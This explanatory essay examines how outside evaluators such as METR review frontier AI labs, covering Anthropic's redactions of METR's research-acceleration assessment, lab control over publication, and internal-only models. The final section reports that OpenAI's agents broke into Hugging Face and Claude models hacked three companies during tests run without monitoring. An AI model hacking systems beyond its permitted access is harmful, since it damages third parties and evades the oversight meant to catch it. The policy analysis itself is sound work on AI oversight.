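Outside evaluators can study unreleased models, internal data and the company's own staff, none of which journal editors see. Evaluators could refuse to vouch for a model, and labs want that approval enough to have promised evaluators access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

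A lab can still ignore government tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute couldn't properly verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that such tests achieve little if a company has no obligation to act on the results.

The lab also chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks.

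The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone placed at one lab from working at another at the same time. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague in the room, and evaluators who see only one lab can't compare its practices with a competitor's.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources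 said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

Reuters also saw a contract that, as Stan describes it, lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, so stricter terms were not inevitable.

Being paid by a lab can make an evaluator cautious even when its contract doesn't require caution. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and has said the system shouldn't work this way. METR did at least one of its 2026 evaluations of Anthropic unpaid, and in August it reported funding commitments of about $71 million. METR depends on the labs mainly for access, which a lab can withdraw.

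### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic's formal power over METR's reports varied during the autumn of 2026:

| Published | Subject | What Anthropic could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Review and edit METR's summary | METR signed off the final text |
| 20 October | Misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Veto or redact the review | No redactions, minor changes |
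| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Redact anything non-public | Anthropic cut most of the key evidence |

Anthropic no longer had a veto over the November report, but it cut the most from that one, probably because METR had seen much more. For the September summary, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of that report. For the November assessment, METR also had data on training methods, computing power and unreleased models. A review may therefore be unredacted only because the evaluators saw nothing worth hiding.

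METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up.

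METR couldn't publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing evidence was hard to describe without revealing it.

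Redactions don't always matter this much. In March 2026 METR saw all five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concluded that disclosing them would add little. Readers had to trust METR's judgment, but at least someone outside the company had checked the redactions.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. The company's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, so a law against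 false statements would probably not have applied, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 filing, the document for investors in its share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

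METR's review may have prompted that statement, or Anthropic might have made it anyway. Either way, a company selling shares has a strong reason to be careful about what it discloses, because investors can sue if a filing misleads them. Securities law may therefore restrain labs better than any journal could, but it protects people who buy shares, so it covers a safety risk only when the risk matters to them.

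### The dispute over the missing evidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the cuts make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

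Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee whose job was to scrutinise AI. He also said the company's reasoning strengthened concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's argument against publication is somewhat persuasive. If the redacted pages explain how to make AI research go faster, publishing them could worsen the problem METR was investigating. The argument is weaker against giving the committee a confidential copy, unless the company expects the committee to leak it.

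METR staff have argued for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity six weeks before the assessment, argues that outside scientists can't help set safety standards if they don't know what the labs know. Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. And it lets labs learn from each other's safety methods, since rivals find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private.

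That last benefit is close to what Anthropic wants to prevent. Cotra wants labs to copy each other's safeguards, while Anthropic worries that other labs will copy its methods for making models more capable. In practice, those safeguards and methods can be hard to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that information companies treat as crucial property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

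Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and notes that METR didn't publish its prompts or code after investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz wanted fewer cuts to the Anthropic assessment but thought them worth accepting if METR could not otherwise have published it. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give legislators the evidence without Anthropic's consent, though the public might still not see it.

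### Would stricter conditions make labs publish less?

A lab that finds a journal's conditions too burdensome can publish on its own blog. In the model, an author who won't lie to an editor accepts a condition only if its burden is less than v − f, the advantage of the journal over the fallback outlet. That advantage is 8 for the academic facing careful venues and 1 for the company. A condition with a burden of 2 would therefore keep the academic but lose the company, and with it any disclosures the reviewers might have obtained.

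The company could also publish nothing, as others may have learned to do from the outcry over Facebook's study. A disclosure rule could even discourage a lab from looking for problems, since it can't be required to report a danger it hasn't found. METR acknowledged this risk in a proposal for greater openness, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

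METR proposed that a company could give the most sensitive details to a government body, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary, and publish the rest. The company would then have less to lose by being frank, but the public would have to rely on the people who saw everything. This also works only if the company agrees to show them, which Anthropic has so far declined to do for Byrne's committee.

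A legal duty deals with the objection more directly, because it applies whether or not the company writes a paper. If the law also requires the company to assess its models, the company can't avoid the duty by skipping the assessment, though it might do one half-heartedly. Outside investigators could help make up for a weak assessment. Cotra wants them to generate new evidence about risks, since the companies' own safety claims are often too vague to confirm or refute.

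Journals could reduce the problem by keeping conditions easy to meet for harmless work. A company with a new proof, for example, has no reason to fill in a long form about human subjects. The strict conditions would then apply only to experiments that might hurt somebody, which are also the ones a company has most reason to withhold.

### Models used only inside the company

Conditions on publication or sale don't apply to a model that a company neither describes nor sells, and such a model can still do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said the evaluations that labs publish before a release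 may not represent how they use the models.

California's law covers some of this gap. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. But the developers write the summaries themselves, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

An evaluator inside the company can check more than a summary. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and the November assessment drew on data about unreleased models. But even an evaluator with good access may miss things. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records in the Hugging Face case "super, super unreliable".

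Anthropic gives this access voluntarily. Amodei has proposed safety legislation, and White described the company's recent measures as first steps towards its principles. Until a law requires labs to admit evaluators, a company that dislikes their findings can stop inviting them.
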